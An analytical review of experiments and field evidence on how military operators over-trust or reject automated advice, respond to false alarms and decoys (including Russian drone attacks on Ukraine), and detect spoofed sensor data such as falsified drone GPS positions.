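The experiment is strong evidence that uncertain people defer to an adviser they cannot check. It is weaker evidence that they ignore contrary evidence, because when participants saw the image again, nothing on it could settle the question. They had to rely on their memory of a picture they had seen for less than a second. The experiment also had no human adviser for comparison, so people might have deferred just as readily to a colleague. The researchers did not intend the task as a model of real military targeting.

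### Nine thousand adults and an aircraft guide

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds, each person completed ten rounds of an aircraft-recognition task. In each round, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or enemy from features they could check, such as the shape of its tail. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The survey described the source as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training. The researchers randomised whether the recommendation was right.

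People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with a recommendation. Horowitz and Kahn expected a little knowledge of AI to make people overconfident in it. They built an index of people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. The predicted chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% at the bottom of the index, 25% in the middle and 16% at the top.

The curve is modest, and its top end is based on only 25 of the roughly 9,000 respondents, those who answered both knowledge questions correctly. The measure also counts any change of answer, whether the advice was good or bad, so a lower figure does not necessarily mean better judgement. Other influences were small too. After AI advice, harder rounds raised the rate of switching by about 3.5 percentage points, and describing the AI as extensively tested raised it by 1.7 points. People who got every practice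 round right switched after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right. Together, all these factors explained less than 2% of the variation in switching in the study's statistical model, so an armed force could not use them to identify the operators most at risk.

People changed their answers most often when a well-trained human analyst advised them. An AI persuaded them more often than a human only when the adviser was still in training, so some of what researchers call automation bias may be ordinary advice-taking.

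### Are soldiers different?

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They looked for automation bias only in the easier rounds, in which a participant could check the advice against the picture and a guide.

When the AI adviser was wrong in the easier rounds, cadets followed its advice at a predicted rate of 8.3% (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%), compared with 18.2% for the public (15.0% to 21.3%). These rates account for differences in age, sex, practice scores, AI background and trust in AI. The odds that a cadet would follow wrong advice were about 0.4 times those for a member of the public. As a share of all easier rounds with an AI adviser, including the roughly half in which the advice was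 right, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% and the public in 9.0%.

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested, but this description made no significant difference to the comparison group. Cadets were keener on AI in general, but slightly more of them disagreed than agreed that it is more accurate than humans. Among the public, agreement exceeded disagreement by 27 percentage points.

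This evidence is encouraging, but it does not show that military training protects operators. The two groups also took the test three years apart, and the public sample came from nine countries. The cadets were much better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right. The public got 52%, barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. The gap remained after the adjustment for practice scores, so skill probably does not explain all of it. Training, selection, motivation and greater exposure to AI by 2025 could each have contributed.

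The result for cadets also rests on just 20 mistakes. These cadets were volunteers from an introductory international relations course, and were offered a tiny amount of course credit to finish a survey that took a median of 12 minutes. None had been on watch for hours, had other duties or faced an enemy. Kahn and colleagues did not measure errors of omission, so the study cannot show whether cadets would notice a threat that the AI failed to flag.

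People accepted wrong advice far more often in Holbrook and colleagues' experiments than in Kahn and colleagues' aircraft task. The figures are not directly comparable, because Holbrook and colleagues counted only cases where the advice contradicted a participant's first answer, while Kahn and colleagues also included rounds in which wrong advice matched a wrong first answer. But part of the gap probably comes from whether people could check the advice. Participants in the easier aircraft rounds could compare a wing with a guide, while those in the drone task had only a fading memory to rely on. A Patriot crew can check the machine's judgement on some tracks but not on others.

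### Rejecting correct advice

*Algorithm aversion* means rejecting an algorithm's advice in favour of one's own judgement despite evidence that the algorithm is more reliable. It can be just as deadly as automation bias, because an operator who rejects a correct "hostile" or "civilian" label may let an attacker through or shoot down an airliner.

Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%. These figures suggest that aversion was far more common than automation bias and that cadets did no better than the public, but they probably exaggerate aversion. The cadets' total of 516 rounds is almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which 236 cadets would have received any AI advice, so it seems to include rounds in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. If so, a cadet who answered correctly, received matching advice and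 kept the same answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

The numbers support this reading. Correct advice should have come up in about 258 of the 516 rounds, and Kahn and colleagues count 229 rejections. If all of these were real rejections, cadets rejected correct advice almost nine times in ten. More likely, most of them had no reason to change their answer. Kahn and colleagues note that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, without distrusting the AI. The study therefore cannot establish which error was more common.

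Researchers have better evidence about when each error is likely. People tend to accept a machine's answer when the task is hard, when they doubt themselves, when they cannot check the answer and when other work competes for their attention. A long run without visible mistakes makes acceptance more likely. People tend to reject advice when they are confident in their own judgement or have little familiarity with AI. Horowitz and Kahn also cite research showing that people distrust a system more after seeing it fail, even if it is normally very reliable. Repeated false alarms can also increase distrust.

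The evidence is mixed on whether higher stakes make people more cautious about a machine's advice. Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people became warier of algorithms as decisions became more serious. But Holbrook and colleagues reminded their participants that mistakes could kill children, and most of them still gave way to random advice. Participants may not have taken simulated deaths as seriously as real ones. High stakes may also make an unsure person more eager for a second opinion.

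The same crew can make both errors at different times, trusting its software too much for months and then too little after one alarming failure. Agreement with good advice can also fade gradually, as it did among the Central Florida students. Reducing one error can increase the other. An operator told to question every recommendation will catch more bad advice but may overrule more good advice. A low rate of following wrong advice is therefore not evidence of good judgement if the operator rarely follows any advice.

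### When an opponent chooses the errors

In these experiments, advice was wrong because it was assigned at random, the automation was imperfect or the algorithm lacked information. None tested advice that an opponent repeatedly made wrong on purpose while adapting to the operator's responses.

An enemy can choose when the machine fails. In the earlier example, the operator is right 80% of the time and the machine 95%, so the operator normally does better to give way when they disagree. But if deception reduces the machine's accuracy to 50% during a raid, the machine will be right in only 20% of their disagreements, and a habit that had worked well until then will usually lead the operator to the wrong judgement. An enemy could leave the software alone for weeks and save the deception for an important attack.

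Deception can also mislead the operator and the machine together, as a good decoy does. The formula's assumption of independence then fails, and the two may not disagree. Accepting the machine's judgement would not be automation bias in this case, because the operator has no contrary evidence to ignore. Making the operator more sceptical of the software would help little without a source of information that the enemy had not manipulated.

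An adaptive opponent could also exploit algorithm aversion. It might trick the software into making some obvious errors, wait for the crew to start overruling the software, and then attack when the software is right. An experiment that measures only how often people accept wrong advice would miss this.

Repeated deception could also help the operator, since a crew that discovers one wrong label has a reason to check the next. These experiments gave people little chance to learn this way. The students in the Tomahawk study made only one decision with a recommendation. Participants in the drone task never found out whether the robot had been right, and those in the aircraft task received feedback in the practice rounds, before they had an adviser. It would take a much longer experiment to measure how quickly operators notice that their software has become unreliable, and whether an opponent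 could adapt faster than they do.

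## What do repeated false alarms and decoys do to the response to a real attack?

People who have heard many false alarms tend to respond to true ones more slowly or less often. Psychologists call this the *cry-wolf effect*, and an enemy can try to produce it by sending decoys until a crew stops treating alarms as urgent. The effect is strong in some laboratory experiments but did not appear in a field study of air traffic controllers. Much of the difference probably comes from whether people can check an alarm for themselves.

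### Compliance and reliance

Joachim Meyer distinguished *compliance*, which means acting when an alarm sounds, from *reliance*, which means staying passive while it is silent. A Patriot crew that responds to every "hostile" label is complying, and one that leaves unflagged tracks alone is relying on the system. According to Meyer, false alarms mainly reduce compliance, and misses mainly reduce reliance.

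This would be a sensible way to behave. False alarms reduce the share of alarms that are real, while the share of silences that are safe depends on how many threats the system misses. In the earlier example of 1,000 tracks, only 16% of alarms were real, but more than 99.9% of unflagged tracks were harmless. An operator could doubt most of that system's alarms and still leave the unflagged tracks alone.

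People do not always keep compliance and reliance apart. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 students follow a moving target with a joystick while watching a hard-to-read gauge for failures. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. Over 80 trials, a third group's alarm gave 32 false alarms and missed no failures, while a fourth group's alarm missed 32 failures and gave no false alarms.

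The misses had the effect Meyer predicted. People whose alarm missed some failures spent more effort watching the gauge, so their joystick work suffered, but when the alarm sounded they responded in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as people with the perfect alarm. False alarms did more damage. People who had them took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, longer than the 0.91 seconds that people with no alarm took to report a failure. Their joystick work was also worse before any alarm had sounded. They seem to have been watching the gauge during silences, although their alarm never missed a failure. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable and annoying that they lower trust in the whole system. Each group had only about eight people.

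*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) reports a different result with student pilots who steered while watching for nearby aircraft. When the alert became more prone to false alarms, the pilots complied with it less but steered better. This may be because misses fell at the same time. The more sensitive setting raised false alarms from 10 to 16 per 80 aircraft but cut misses from 10 to 4, so the pilots had good reason to trust the alert when it stayed silent. Dixon and colleagues' students got more false alarms without fewer misses. Designers of real alarms usually have to trade false alarms against misses, as in the pilot study.

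### Alarms that people cannot check

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding coordination task and interrupted it with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the same share of alarms as were true, which is called *probability matching*. The other 10% responded to all of the alarms or to none.

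Probability matching, which here means responding to alarms at the rate at which they are true, is a poor strategy for someone who cannot tell true alarms from false ones. If a quarter of alarms are true and the operator responds to a quarter of all alarms, the operator will respond to only a quarter of the real threats and make the right decision on 62.5% of alarms. Someone who ignores every alarm will be right on 75% of them but will miss every attack.

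Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) ran four experiments with 256 students in a simulated chemical plant (*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*). An alarm flagged faulty containers while the students did arithmetic to order supplies. The alarm's sensitivity stayed the same, but the researchers varied how many containers were faulty, so that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of alarms were true.

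In the first experiment, the 56 participants had no way to check an alarm. By the second half, people for whom 10% of alarms were true responded to about 16% of them, while people for whom 70% or 90% were true responded to nearly all. Individuals varied widely around these averages. Of the 35 people whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than nine in ten, 16 responded to some and ignored others, and three responded to almost every one. A unit with an acceptable average response rate could therefore include an operator who has stopped responding.

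### Alarms that people can check

In the second experiment, 80 people could look up the data behind an alarm. A check always gave the right answer, but it took about eight seconds, during which they could not do the arithmetic. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when 90% of alarms were false, people checked most of them, and they made the right decision on 98% of alarms.

People judged alarms less accurately when the alarms were more reliable. When 70% of alarms were true, people judged only 82% of alarms correctly, because they accepted more without checking. This resembles the complacency that reliable automation produces. Constant checking also reduced the number of orders people completed. Among people whose alarms were true half the time or less, those who could check completed about 61 orders on average, compared with 75 for those who could not.

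Manzey and colleagues then tried to bring back the cry-wolf effect. Lengthening each check to about 14 seconds had little effect, and only three of 60 people ignored more than 80% of their alarms. Adding a third task had a larger effect when 90% of alarms were false. People in that group ignored many alarms, and three of the 12 ignored more than 90% of them. When 70% of alarms were false, people still checked most of them despite the extra work.

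A crew in a raid would probably be worse off than these students, because a raid adds work and alarms at the same time, and a good decoy is built to pass the check. A busy crew may also fail to notice when its software starts to miss threats. In the second experiment, when the share of silences that were safe dropped from 98% to 93%, people went from checking almost no silences to about 40% of them. With the third task, the same drop raised checking to only about 9%.

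Across all four experiments, false alarms and misses had largely separate effects, which supports Meyer's prediction over the view of Dixon and colleagues. But the groups with the most false alarms also had the fewest misses, so the experiments were a weak test of whether false alarms reduce reliance.

### Fighter pilots and air traffic controllers

Trained people with a strong reason to respond can also show the effect. Cafarelli and Hansman (1998), in *Effect Of False Alarm Rate On Pilot Use And Trust Of Automation*, tested US Air Force F-16 pilots in a high-fidelity simulator. The pilots flew combat and non-combat missions with a missile warning sensor that had two levels of automation and was set to one of three false-alarm rates.

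In a master's thesis on the same experiment, Cafarelli reports that as false alarms increased, pilots trusted the sensor less, reacted to its alerts more slowly, and had their aircraft hit by more missiles. The slowing seemed to level off at the higher false alarm rates. Pilots who barely trusted the sensor still preferred to keep some automation on, because spotting a missile unaided is very hard. But false alarms led them to choose the lower level of automation, even though the higher level gave them a better chance of survival.

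Air traffic controllers are the main counterexample. Their software gives a conflict alert when it predicts that two aircraft will come too close. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar data around 497 of these alerts at five facilities. For each alert, it determined whether the alert was true, whether an aircraft changed course, how long the controller took to respond, and whether the aircraft ended up closer than the rules allow.

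Overall, 47% of the alerts were false. Facilities with more false alerts had no more missed or delayed responses to true ones, and no more cases of aircraft getting too close. Controllers often acted before the alert sounded. The journal version, *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (2009), analysed 495 alerts and found that 45% were false, with a range from 28% to 58%. Centres with more false alerts had more alerts that nobody acted on, but the researchers found no evidence that these were true alerts.

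Controllers may be protected because they follow the aircraft on radar and know where each one is going, so an alert often concerns a pair they have already noticed. The aircraft also identify themselves and follow instructions. One result in the journal version fits this explanation. When a conflict was harder to visualise, controllers relied more on the system's silence and complied less with its alerts. A Patriot crew is less able to check the software, because its display draws on the same radar data and the aircraft it most needs to identify may be trying to deceive it.

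These controllers may also have had too few false alerts to produce the effect, since about half of their alerts were true. Manzey and colleagues cite a 1995 experiment by David Getty and colleagues in which people responded quickly when 39% or more of alarms were true and slowed down markedly only at 25%. And five facilities are too few to reveal a small effect.

Other warnings have much worse records. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 91% of low-altitude warnings at en-route facilities were nuisances, compared with 62% of conflict alerts. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) reports that 313 of 315 conflict alerts in West African upper airspace over 11 months were false. Two true alerts are far too few to tell whether controllers there had become slower to respond to real ones.

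### What decoys do to the best decision

Suppose that an enemy replaces 40 of the 990 harmless tracks in the earlier example with decoys that trigger an alarm 80% of the time:

| | Tracks | Share that trigger an alarm | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 10 | 95% | 9.5 |
| Decoy | 40 | 80% | 32 |
| Harmless | 950 | 5% | 47.5 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 89 |

The share of alarms that are real falls from about 16% to 11%. A crew that matched its response rate to the share of real alarms, as most of the students in Bliss and colleagues' study did, would respond to about one of the ten attackers.

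A crew that tries to check every alarm can run out of time. At 30 seconds each, the original 59 alarms take about half an hour to check, and the new total of 89 takes about 45 minutes. If the crew has only half an hour, it will leave about a third of the alarms unchecked, including roughly three real attackers, even if its attitude to alarms has not changed.

Decoys also change how much evidence a crew should demand before firing. In signal detection theory, the best cut-off is β, and its formula includes the ratio of noise to signal. For a crew judging alarms, this is the ratio of false alarms to real ones, and the evidence is any information beyond the alarm itself, such as the track's route or a camera image.

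Suppose first that the stakes are equal, so β is this ratio. Without decoys, β is 49.5 ÷ 9.5, or about 5.2. With them, it is 79.5 ÷ 9.5, or about 8.4. Suppose also that the evidence on a track is six times as likely to come from an attacker as from anything else that triggers an alarm. The crew should fire at the track on a day without decoys and hold fire on a day with them, even if it is a real attacker and looks the same on both days. A crew that knows about the decoys may therefore let attackers through even when it makes the best use of what it knows.

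A crew that mistakes the decoys for attackers makes the opposite error. It believes that 41.5 of the 89 alarms are real, which gives a β of about 1.1. It therefore fires on very slight evidence, even though more than half the alarms come from harmless tracks. The same 40 decoys make one crew more hesitant and the other more aggressive because the crews have different beliefs about how many alarms are real.

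Crews can also respond differently to the same alarm because their stakes differ. If a crew that knows about the decoys considers a missed attacker 20 times as serious as a wrong shot, its β falls from 8.4 to about 0.4. At any value below 1, the alarm alone is enough reason to fire unless other evidence points the other way. That may be reasonable for a gun crew protecting a power station under closed airspace, but it would be reckless near an airliner route. The formula also uses one average penalty for all false alarms, although firing at a decoy wastes ammunition and firing at an airliner can kill its passengers.

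### Decoys in mass drone attacks

Russian strikes on Ukraine now usually begin with many hundreds of attack drones flying alongside decoys to saturate air defences, according to an analysis by the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, which Breaking Defense (2026) described in August. Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month* puts the price of a Gerbera, a common decoy, at $2,000 to $3,000, compared with $50,000 to $70,000 for a Shahed-136 attack drone. It also reports that Ukrainian air defence systems cannot tell the two apart.

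Estimates of the share of decoys are fairly consistent. Frontliner puts it at 35% to 40% in large attacks, and the Ukrainian Air Force spokesman quoted in Ukrinform's *Russians use about 60% of Shahed drones, 40% of decoy drones* puts it at 40%. The German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung (2026) counted 5,059 long-range drones in February 2026. About 63% were Shahed-type drones, and most of the rest were decoys.

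At these rates, about six in ten drones are armed, far above the 11% in the example. Most people in the laboratory kept responding to alarms that were true this often. A crew's alarms may be less reliable than the mix of drones suggests, because radar also picks up other things. Hasselhoff (2026), in *Drohnenabwehr der Ukraine*, describes a radar map that shows birds and clouds as well as drones, though the air force marks the hostile drones for the crews. Still, decoys in Ukraine probably do more harm by using up time and interceptors than by teaching crews to ignore alarms.

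A drone that defenders recognise as a decoy is no longer safe to ignore. Some decoys carry explosives, and The Kyiv Independent's *Russia adapts decoy drone for one-way attacks* reports that Russia has enlarged the Gerbera into an attack drone with a 25-kilogram warhead. Militarnyi's *OSINT* (2026) reports that others carry equipment for locating Ukrainian radars. Ukraine uses a similar mixture against Russian crews. A Ukrainian commander quoted in *Russia faces a new challenge as Ukraine reveals clever strategy* spoke of sending hundreds of decoys, some empty and some armed.

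Several Russian tactics seem designed to attract a response. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, says in LB.ua's *Радник міністра оборони* (2026) that dozens of Parodiya decoys circled over the Kyiv region in early May 2026 to distract air defences. Russia has also fitted dummy air-to-air missiles to some Shahed drones. In *Russians mount missile decoys on Shahed drones to mislead Ukraine's air defense*, Beskrestnov predicts that interceptor units from different services will all try to destroy such an "important" target. This would be the opposite of the cry-wolf effect, because too many crews would respond to one false cue.

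Some crews can check what they are shooting at. Moskalenko explains in *Russia's faster Shaheds could rival ballistic missiles this winter* (2026) that radar guides an interceptor drone to the right area, but its operator must then find the target through a camera. Cloud, fog and rain make this much harder. Other crews have almost no time to check. A gunner outside Kyiv told The Kyiv Independent (*With Kyiv's air defense crews as they race to keep up*, 2026) that he has about five seconds to engage a target, less than the eight seconds Manzey and colleagues' participants needed for their quickest check.

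Interception rates are weak evidence of whether decoys have made crews slower. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung reported that by late spring 2026, these rates had been rising faster than the number of drones, largely because of new defence systems. That makes a widespread collapse in crews' responses unlikely, but better equipment could have hidden a smaller decline. Meduza's *Why Russia’s jet-powered ‘Geran’ drones are so hard to shoot down* (2026) reported that by September the rate over Kyiv was falling, as Russia sent nearly continuous waves and more jet-powered drones. Faster targets could explain that fall even if crews were as alert as before.

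Ukraine could measure the effect more directly by recording how long crews take to respond to each real attacker and comparing nights with many decoys to nights with few. The comparison would need to account for the size of the attack, because crews might respond more slowly on busy nights even if they took every alarm seriously. The Institute for Science and International Security's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* notes that the share of drones that are armed can reach 80% when Russia launches only a limited number, so nights with many decoys are also likely to be the busiest.

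## Can operators tell that they are being deceived?

Ukrainian crews know that many of the drones flying at them are decoys, even when they cannot tell which ones. An operator has a harder problem when nothing on the display suggests that an enemy has tampered with it. In the few experiments on this, people were fairly good at judging whether a warning of an attack was true, but worse at noticing attacks and false data that came without a warning.

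### How deception differs from a fault

A broken sensor may freeze, drop out or report an aircraft at an impossible height, and it keeps failing in the same way whatever the operator does. An enemy, by contrast, chooses false data that the operator will find plausible and can change it when the operator starts to doubt it.

*Drone Hack*, by Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, describes a test in which a radio signal from half a mile away made a drone's GPS receiver report that the drone was rising straight up. This let the sender force the drone downwards. An operator who saw only the GPS altitude would have had no sign that the drone was falling.

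Even after an incident, outsiders may be unable to tell deception from a fault. In December 2011, Iran captured a CIA surveillance drone with only minor damage. An Iranian engineer claimed that Iran had jammed the drone's communication links, which made it switch to an autopilot guided only by GPS. A test on a drone that relied on civil GPS makes capture by false GPS signals more plausible, but it cannot confirm the engineer's account.

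Operators usually guard against deception by checking a second source, but this works only if the enemy does not control that source too. Suppose an operator thinks there is a 10% chance that a drone's reported position is false, and a second source agrees with 95% of true positions and 5% of false ones. If the second source agrees with the reported position, the chance that the position is false drops to about 0.6%. Now suppose that in half of all deceptions the enemy also controls the second source, and makes it agree as often as it would with a true position. Agreement then lowers the chance only to about 5.5%. If the enemy controls the second source in every deception, agreement leaves the chance at 10%.

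Software can compare several sensors and raise an alarm when they disagree. *Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols* (Elfar, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) explains how an attacker who controls enough of the sensors can avoid the alarm by adding small errors that build up gradually. For example, a drone flying at 100 km/h with a heading error of one degree drifts sideways by about 30 metres a minute. This is hard to notice in any single minute, but after an hour the drone is about 1.7 km off course.

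The most useful second source of information is one that the enemy would find difficult to falsify. For example, an enemy who falsifies a drone's GPS position cannot change the ground beneath its camera. Another display fed by the same radar or data link adds little.

### What suspicion involves

An operator who has a good second source still needs a reason to check it, such as suspicion. Researchers had written much about trust in automation but little about suspicion when Bobko, Barelka and Hirshfield (2014) proposed a model of it in *The Construct of State-Level Suspicion*. They treat suspicion as a temporary state of mind rather than a personality trait, with three parts that occur together: uncertainty about the information, a belief that someone may intend harm, and mental effort to work out what is going on.

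When a drone drifts off course, an operator who is sure that wind is the cause has no uncertainty and so no suspicion. An operator who is unsure but thinks only of faults will call a technician. One who is certain of an attack is no longer merely suspicious and can respond to it. An operator who feels uneasy but is too busy to think about it never becomes fully suspicious. Suspicion also differs from distrust, since an operator can distrust an old sensor without thinking that anyone has tampered with it.

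On this definition, an enemy can prevent suspicion by removing any one of its parts. Misleading deception removes uncertainty. An innocent explanation, such as a fault the crew has seen before, hides the hostile intent. A well-timed raid leaves the operator no time to think. Ambiguity-increasing deception is more likely to make a crew suspicious, but the enemy may not mind if it wants to delay them.

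### When the attack detector fails

Gay, Horowitz and colleagues (2019), in *Operator Suspicion and Human-Machine Team Performance under Mission Scenarios*, applied this theory in an experiment with 32 Air Force officers. Each officer supervised an unmanned ground vehicle in eight simulated missions, with help from a "sentinel", software that warns of cyber-attacks. In some missions the sentinel missed an attack, and in others it gave a false alarm. The researchers scored the officers' decisions on how desirable they were and how long they took.

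When the sentinel gave a false alarm, 95.3% of the officers' responses were highly desirable. When it missed an attack, 17.2% were less desirable, and the researchers classed 21.9% as over-reliance. If these two groups do not overlap, about four in ten responses to a missed attack were flawed. The percentages are consistent with 64 responses in each situation, or two missions per officer.

Part of this difference probably arises because a false alarm gives the officer a specific claim to check, and the officer can find that nothing is wrong. When the sentinel misses an attack, the officer must first notice something odd and then believe it even though the sentinel has raised no alarm.

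The officers often noticed. During attacks that triggered no alert, they became more suspicious and looked for more information. An alert raised suspicion when it came with a real attack but not when it came alone. In *Operator Suspicion and Detection/Response to Cyber-Attacks on Unmanned Systems*, a dissertation on the same line of research, Gay suggests that an alert prompts a wider search for information, which can then lead to suspicion.

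This is encouraging because it suggests that officers weighed the evidence instead of simply believing the sentinel. Gay and colleagues point out that military training normally teaches operators to trust their systems. But the missions gave officers unusually good reason to expect trouble. If each officer had two missed attacks and two false alarms, at least half of the eight missions contained an attack or an alert, far more than a crew would see on most real watches.

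### The cost of suspicion

Higher suspicion was associated with slower and less desirable responses. Suspicion includes a search for explanations, which takes time, and this would explain the slower responses.

The link between suspicion and worse decisions is harder to interpret. A missed attack made officers suspicious and also made the right decision harder to find, so the two could occur together even if suspicion did no harm. To learn whether suspicion itself makes decisions worse, researchers would have to make some officers more suspicious than others in otherwise identical missions.

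Gay's dissertation reports a negative correlation between suspicion and response time, which would normally mean that suspicious officers responded faster. It also reports that performance rose with response time. Both results would fit the 2019 article if a higher response-time score meant a faster response, but the dissertation's summary does not explain the scoring.

Even if suspicion never distorts judgement, the time it takes can be costly. Imagine a crew with a track that its software has labelled hostile. If the label comes from a deception, firing will destroy a friendly aircraft. A one-minute check would reveal 80% of deceptions and never cast doubt on a correct label. But if the track really is an attacker, the delay raises its chance of getting through by 10 percentage points. Suppose that losing the friendly aircraft and letting the attacker through are equally bad, and let p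 be the chance of deception. Checking is then worthwhile if:

0.8 × p > 0.1 × (1 − p)

This is true when p is above about 11%. If the attacker is faster and the same delay causes a loss of 30 percentage points, p must be above about 27%. A sensible crew will therefore check less when it has less time, and an enemy can exploit this by combining deception with a fast attack.

### Comparing the camera with the map

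Researchers at Duke University tested whether people could detect false GPS positions by comparing a drone's camera view with its reported place on a map. *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection* (Zhu, Cummings and colleagues, 2019) analysed the strategies they used. The 36 participants, aged 19 to 34, each completed two 18-minute sessions, one with three simulated drones and one with six. Their main task was to count road intersections when a drone reached its target, but they also had to steer the drones around hazards.

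During an attack, a drone turned 30 to 60 degrees off its course. The operator received a notice 10 to 20 seconds later that this drone might be under attack. Each participant received 15 notices over the two sessions, and seven were false alarms. The operator could compare roads or buildings in the camera view with the map and send the drone home if the two did not match.

Participants correctly identified 78% of the real attacks and 84% of the false alarms. They could tell the two apart fairly well (d′ ≈ 1.8) and were only slightly reluctant to report an attack (c ≈ 0.1). They got everything right in 32% of sessions and more than 80% right in another 33%. Even so, 12 participants lost at least one drone to an attack.

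Using six drones instead of three did not significantly reduce people's accuracy in judging attacks, but it raised the average hazard damage score from 9.6 to 31.4. Participants may have protected their accuracy on attacks by giving less attention to steering.

Checking for attacks had no detectable effect on how accurately people did their main task, counting intersections. But people who spent longer counting tended to judge attacks less accurately (r = −0.275), so counting may have interfered with checking. The experiment did not assign counting times at random, however, and slower participants may have been worse at both tasks.

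People who took longer to judge attacks were less often right (r = −0.375). The researchers took this as support for early decisions, but it could equally mean that difficult cases take longer, or that skilled people are both quick and accurate. People with more video-game experience judged attacks more accurately, which fits the skill explanation. An armed force that told operators to decide faster because of this correlation might cause more mistakes.

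Elfar and colleagues report 641 location checks by 36 participants, apparently in the same experiment. Participants used road patterns in 59.3% of checks and were wrong in 15.0% of those. They were wrong slightly more often when they used terrain (20.4%) or landmarks such as distinctive buildings (19.3%). Zhu and colleagues identified two main strategies for detecting attacks and found no significant difference in accuracy between them.

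The experiment is good evidence that people can use a trustworthy camera to check a specific warning, even with little training. It did not test whether they would have become suspicious on their own, because a notice always told them which drone to check and roughly when. The attacks were also easy to see, since the smallest turn was more than 16 times the difference in direction that people can detect on average, which is about 1.8 degrees. A drone drifting by one degree would have been much harder to catch.

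To study a more careful attacker, Elfar and colleagues built a mathematical model of a drone crossing a map of 100 squares. The attacker pushes the drone slightly off course at each step, and the operator can check its location from time to time. They estimated the chance of a correct check from how similar pairs of places on the map looked to people. The longer the drone flew without a check, the lower the guaranteed chance of a correct check tended to be, probably because an attacker with more time can push the drone to more places, including some that look like its reported location. On that map, the drone needed more than four checks to have any guaranteed chance of reaching its target against the worst possible attack.

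The same researchers then showed people a picture of the drone's target and two pictures of places where an attacker might take the drone instead, and asked them to choose the place they were less likely to confuse with the target. Those with very little time mostly chose the upper picture because they had no time to look at the lower one. So even a camera view that the enemy cannot falsify is of little use to an operator who has no time to examine it.

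### Warnings about corrupted data

The Duke notices pointed to one drone, but intelligence staff may know only that an enemy has tampered with something. *Inside the Fence* (Biros, George and Zmud, 2005) tested more general warnings in a field experiment. The researchers manipulated some of the data from a computer system, then measured how much of the false data the professionals using it found and how often they called good data false.

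People warned that the data might be poor found more of the manipulated data. Those who also received brief training just before the task found more of it too, but they called good data false more often. The researchers report this increase in false alarms only for warnings combined with training. Warnings alone may therefore have raised sensitivity (d′), perhaps because people looked harder, while the added training may only have made people more willing to call data false.

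Even the people who were best at detecting manipulated data found only 25% of it. People who found more of it completed their tasks more accurately but spent longer on each problem, while people who raised more false alarms were less accurate.

Two Air Force theses that Biros supervised examined warnings in simulated command posts. Fields (2001), in *The Effect of External Safeguards on Human-Information System Trust*, ran two experiments that manipulated the information people received. Neither found that an attack changed how much people relied on the system. According to Daly (2002), in *Task Load and Automation Use in an Uncertain Environment*, Fields's participants said they had been too busy to contact a source that could verify the information, or had forgotten they could.

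Fields also varied how effective people believed outside safeguards to be. He had expected people who believed the safeguards were stronger to rely on the system more, but they relied on it less, possibly because hearing about protection reminded them that there was something to protect against. Daly considered the result inconclusive.

Daly then tested workload directly. Forty Air Force graduate students and officer cadets played weapons directors on an AWACS, an airborne radar and command aircraft. They sent fighters against enemy aircraft by accepting the software's recommendations or by giving orders manually, which took at least three mouse clicks. Half were told in their briefing that an attack had made the recommendation software about 15% less effective and reliable. Half of each group had a heavy workload, with about 2.5 times as many aircraft and other resources to deal with, so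 there were ten people in each of the four conditions.

| | Trust in the software (1 to 6) | Recommendations accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No attack announced, light workload | 4.7 | 82% |
| No attack announced, heavy workload | 4.9 | 84% |
| Attack announced, light workload | 3.5 | 42% |
| Attack announced, heavy workload | 3.4 | 62% |

Among the people who had heard about the attack, the busy ones trusted the software no more than the less busy ones but accepted far more of its advice. Everyone in both groups said afterwards that the briefing had indicated an attack, so the busy people had not overlooked the warning. They probably accepted advice they distrusted because they did not have time to give every order manually. Measuring operators' trust with a survey could therefore fail to show how much they will rely on a suspect system in a raid.

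The announced attack had not happened. Daly had wanted to corrupt the data during the session, but the computers were not powerful enough, so the recommendations were as good as before. The warning made people more willing to reject advice but gave them no way to tell good advice from bad. Those with a light workload rejected 58% of recommendations after hearing of a 15% loss of reliability. This could still have been rational, since some may have thought they could do better by hand. Daly did not test whether their manual orders led to better or worse results.

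Daly also saw an offensive use for the finding. An armed force could slow its opponents' decisions without corrupting any data by convincing them that it had attacked their software. An enemy does not always need to keep a deception secret, and may gain more from a crew that suspects everything than from one that believes a single false track.

### Deception that lasts for weeks

These experiments probably overstate how well an operator would detect a long deception, because most participants had some reason to expect an attack. The Duke participants received notices about where to look, and the officers in Gay and colleagues' experiment met one problem after another. Biros and colleagues' result may be a better guide to unmarked false data, and even their best participants missed three-quarters of it. But their participants were not watching for weapons or aircraft, so that figure may not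 apply to a weapon crew.

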